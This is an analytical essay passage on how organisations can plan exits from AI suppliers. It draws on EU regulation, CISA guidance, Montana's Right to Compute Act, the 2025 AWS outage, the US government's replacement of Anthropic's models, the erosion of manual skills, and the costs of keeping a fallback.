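The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already requires financial firms to have exit strategies for any technology service that supports a "critical or important" function. *Article 28.8*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, covers a supplier's failure, a decline in quality, disruption from a faulty service and the end of a contract. Firms must also test their exit plans. The European Commission has added more detailed rules on the policies firms must have for these contracts.

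The act doesn't single out AI, but a bank that relied on a hosted model to approve payments would probably need an exit strategy for it. The bank could plan to have staff approve payments again, if it had enough of them, instead of switching to a second model.

The EU's Data Act places duties on suppliers instead. Most of it has applied since 12 September 2025, and it aims to help customers change cloud provider or use several at once, according to Penningtons' *Why cloud service providers should review their contracts*. It covers software that customers use over the internet, which probably includes many hosted AI services.

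Under the EU Data Act, a customer can start a switch with two months' notice, and the supplier normally has 30 days to complete it. The customer has another 30 days to retrieve data. A-Team Insight's *EU Data Act + DORA* adds that the act is phasing out switching fees and allows extensions in some cases. During the switch, the old supplier must give reasonable help and keep the service running, according to the text in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VI*.

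These rules help a customer leave a supplier whose service still works. They help little in a sudden failure, because the supplier cannot keep a service running when its computers are down. The rules also help customers move their data, but a new model may respond differently to the same instructions, so the invoice company would have to test the new model on old bills before letting it pay new ones.

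### Industrial systems and the Montana law

On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies from six other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers AI in systems that control physical equipment, such as those at dams and wastewater plants. It recommends that every process using AI have a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. It also advises operators to work out how to bypass or replace the AI and to include those steps in their emergency plans.

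The guidance also covers AI systems that keep running but get worse. Operators should set minimum levels of safety and performance in advance, and go back to a system without AI if the results fall below them. When they buy equipment, they should ask whether it can work without a constant connection to the supplier, and make sure they can turn off its AI features themselves.

This is close to a complete specification for an exit path, but it is voluntary. In Montana, legislators considered making something similar compulsory.

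As introduced in January 2025, the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) would have required both a stop path and an exit path for critical infrastructure that an AI system controlled wholly or partly. The operator would have needed to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have needed a fallback and a plan for continuing to run the facility without AI, and would have had to test these arrangements and review them every year.

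Legislators removed both requirements before the governor signed the bill on 16 April. The Montana law as enacted only requires the operator to write a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The operator writes the policy "after deploying the system", and the law sets no deadline and requires no testing. A plan made under federal rules also meets the requirement.

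The final version also covers fewer systems. It applies only to AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in, a "consequential decision", a term the act does not define. It excludes many chatbots, provided their terms of use prohibit unlawful content.

The changes could also make it harder for Montana's agencies and local governments to require exits. Under the act, they can restrict the private use of computers for lawful purposes only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary for a compelling government interest. The original bill's examples of such an interest included ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could return to human control. The enacted version replaces this with ensuring that the facility has a policy. The list is not exhaustive, so an agency could still argue that a working fallback is necessary, and the legislature can amend the law.

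MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* confirms that an amendment removed the shutdown duty. Nine months after the governor signed the act, Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still described it as "requiring shutdowns", so people who rely on summaries may think Montana has this protection.

### What the AWS outage revealed

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the world's largest cloud provider, divides its data centres into regions so that customers can keep backups far from the originals. On 19 October 2025, at 11.48 p.m. Pacific time, its region in northern Virginia began to fail. The disruption lasted about 14 and a half hours and affected at least hundreds of companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Amazon Cloud Outage Exposes Corporate Risk of Vendor Dependency* (2025). *Major AWS outage*, a news report copied to an Australian mailing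 list, lists Perplexity, an AI search service, and the apps of Lloyds, a British bank, among the affected services.

The failure began in a program that AWS had duplicated for safety. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains that three copies of the program, each in a separate location, kept the network addresses of a widely used database up to date. One copy was running unusually late and replaced the current list of addresses with an old one. Another copy, which had just finished a newer update and was deleting outdated lists, deleted the old list while it was in use. This left the database with no addresses. None of the three copies could repair the damage, so engineers had to fix it by hand.

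Customers who kept a live copy of the database in another region could still use that copy, though recent changes reached it slowly. This is good evidence that a second path can work when it is already running.

Customers who planned to start their backup only when they needed it could have had more trouble. Machines already running in Virginia mostly kept working, but AWS could not reliably start new ones there until 1.50 the following afternoon. Britain's 1887 mining act guarded against a similar problem by requiring the lifting gear at each exit to be constantly available.

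Other regions also depended on Virginia. For about an hour and a half, some customers could not sign in to the control panels for regions where the machines were working normally. Over roughly the same period, customers in every region had trouble with Redshift, a data analysis service, because it used a system in Virginia to check which groups a user belonged to. Customers who had set up separate local accounts on Redshift avoided the problem because they had an independent way in.

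The most useful example for AI is AWS's customer support site, which moved to another region as planned but still locked out legitimate users for nearly three hours. The lockout happened because a component that supplied account information began returning incorrect data. AWS had designed the site to ignore this component if it failed to respond, but not if it responded incorrectly.

An AI system can fail in the same way. If the hospital's triage system crashes, everyone will notice and the nurses can take over. But a backup triggered only by a crash won't start if the system keeps running and ranks heart attacks below sprained ankles. CISA's advice to set performance limits in advance addresses this only if someone checks the system's rankings against another source, such as a nurse's own assessment of a sample of patients.

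The invoice company should therefore ask a second AI supplier where its models run and how customers sign in. Competing AI developers may rent computers from the same cloud provider. If both suppliers' models run in the same cloud region, the second contract protects the company against a developer's bankruptcy but not against another outage like this one.

### Replacing Anthropic in the US government

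AWS customers had no warning. The US government's break with Anthropic was slower and tested whether large organisations could leave an AI supplier whose models still worked.

Anthropic wanted the military to agree not to use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon refused to accept limits on lawful uses. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told most agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI immediately and gave the Pentagon six months, according to PBS. The Pentagon also designated the company a supply-chain risk, which extended the ban to contractors' work for the military. Anthropic went to court, and Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company lost an appeal on 25 September.

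Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The Treasury said it was ending all use, and the health department told its staff to use ChatGPT and Gemini instead, according to The Star's *State Department switches to OpenAI as US agencies start phasing out Anthropic* (2026).

The State Department moved its internal chatbot from Claude to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Defense One (2026) reported that the replacement's training data ended in May 2024, 13 months earlier than Claude's. Staff who had built their own tools on Claude had until 6 March, a week after the president's order, to move them. This exit left staff with a working chatbot, but it had no information about more than a year of world events unless someone supplied it.

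The Pentagon took much longer because other companies had built Claude into military systems. One was Maven, which the software company Palantir supplies and the military used to analyse intelligence. A memo of 6 March, obtained by CBS News, gave the department and its contractors 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Only the Pentagon's chief information officer could grant exemptions, and only for critical missions.

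Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the deadline moved twice, from 27 August to 2 September under the March memo, and then to 29 September under an almost identical memo in April. On 10 September, two weeks after the first deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved and that the work on Maven had moved months earlier. BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported in early October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools.

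The move therefore took about seven months, more than twice the three months that the Data Act normally allows for notice and switching. It took this long even though the military could keep using Claude in the meantime and several competitors wanted the work. Classified systems are unusually hard to change, so a typical business might switch faster, but replacing a deeply embedded model would probably still take longer than a weekend.

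Finding every use of a supplier's products can also be difficult. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) quotes a warning that contractors might struggle to show their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A company that keeps a list of where it uses each model could start replacing any of them immediately.

People involved in the switch have described it as a success. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that replacing Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Michael said that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Both men had reasons to praise the switch, since Palantir sells Maven and Michael was defending the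 ban. Neither gave measurements, such as how often analysts made mistakes before and after the change.

Vincent also quotes an anonymous official who pays for Claude at home and finishes in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government computers. The official blamed restrictions on the military's unclassified AI platform, which did not let users build agents or connect the AI to their email, so the difference does not show that the replacement models are worse.

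Michael's most useful comment was that relying on one model had been a mistake, whether or not the Pentagon had a dispute with its developer. The Pentagon now uses several. If it keeps at least two of them ready for each important task, it should be able to stop using one much faster next time. Having several suppliers will help less if each task still depends on a single model, just as a second mine shaft did not help men whose seam had no connection to it.

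### Keeping people in practice

Having people do the work themselves is the only exit that doesn't depend on another computer system, but people can lose the ability to do it. The CISA guidance warns that operators who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when the AI fails. It recommends training operators to check the AI's output in other ways, including with their own senses.

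There is some evidence from medicine that this happens. A 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* examined colonoscopies in Poland. In a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors had become used to AI that helps spot growths, their detection rate fell in examinations without it.

A comparison over time cannot prove that AI caused the fall, because the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. Nor does it show how much practice would have prevented the fall. But these doctors still handled the camera and watched the screen themselves. A nurse who has stopped sorting patients altogether could lose more skill than a doctor who has help with one part of a task.

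A hospital could let its nurses practise working without its AI triage system by turning the system off for one shift a month. But if the hospital has 30 triage nurses and five work on each shift, each nurse would practise only twice a year. For every nurse to practise monthly, the system would have to be off for six shifts a month, or about 7 per cent of the total if there are three shifts a day. If the AI is better than the nurses at spotting urgent cases, patients who arrive during those shifts will get worse care.

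It might be better for nurses to assess some patients before they see the AI's recommendation. They would practise on real cases, and the AI could still catch their mistakes. The hospital could also compare the two sets of decisions over time to see whether the nurses were losing skill or the AI was getting worse.

The hospital would still need an occasional full drill, because this exercise would not reveal that the patient records go offline with the AI. A drill is useful only if someone is required to fix the problems it finds. Managers at Pike River learned from a test climb that their emergency exit was nearly unusable, but the mine kept relying on it.

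### What an exit costs, and who should be exempt

Reliable figures for the cost of a second AI supplier or regular drills are hard to find, but a simple calculation shows what matters. The yearly value of an exit is roughly

*outages per year × hours per outage × loss per hour × share of the loss that the exit prevents*

Suppose the invoice company expects a 15-hour outage every two years, loses £2,000 for each hour of it, and could avoid 80 per cent of that loss by having an exit. The exit is then worth 0.5 × 15 × £2,000 × 0.8, or £12,000 a year. If a second contract and regular drills cost £20,000 a year, it would be sensible for the company to do without them and perhaps rely on its clerks.

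A hospital with the same costs and losses would reach the same answer if it counted only its own money. But if an outage causes £10,000 of harm to patients every hour, the exit is worth another £60,000 a year. The owners of Hartley faced a similar calculation, since most of the benefit of a second shaft would have gone to the miners. A legal duty is easiest to justify where someone other than the buyer would suffer if the AI system failed.

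Insurance only partly fills the gap. *AWS Outage Shows Vendor Dependency Risks* (Coyer and Alafriz, 2025) reports that cyber insurance often pays only after a waiting period, and that smaller firms have little power to negotiate better protection from dominant suppliers. Larger customers have more power, and some already ask AI suppliers for the right to stop a system, according to a lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. A law could give small customers similar rights without each having to hire a lawyer.

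Exemptions would be better based on how many people could suffer serious harm before the service returned than on an organisation's size alone. A small water company may be the only supplier in its town, while a huge retailer can lose its product recommendations for a day without hurting anyone. An organisation that uses AI to summarise meetings or suggest films should not need an exit plan.

Small organisations that provide essential services could share a fallback, much as neighbouring collieries connected their workings. Two clinics might agree to take each other's urgent patients. They would have to check that they used different AI systems, because if a shared system failed, both might need help on the same day.

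Exempting small suppliers is harder to justify. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that the Data Act's switching duties have no exception for small and medium-sized providers. This protects their customers, who may be more likely to need an exit because a small supplier can easily go out of business. But the cost of compliance could discourage new suppliers, leaving customers with fewer suppliers to switch to. Regulators could reduce that cost by publishing standard contracts and data formats, while still requiring every supplier to let its customers leave.
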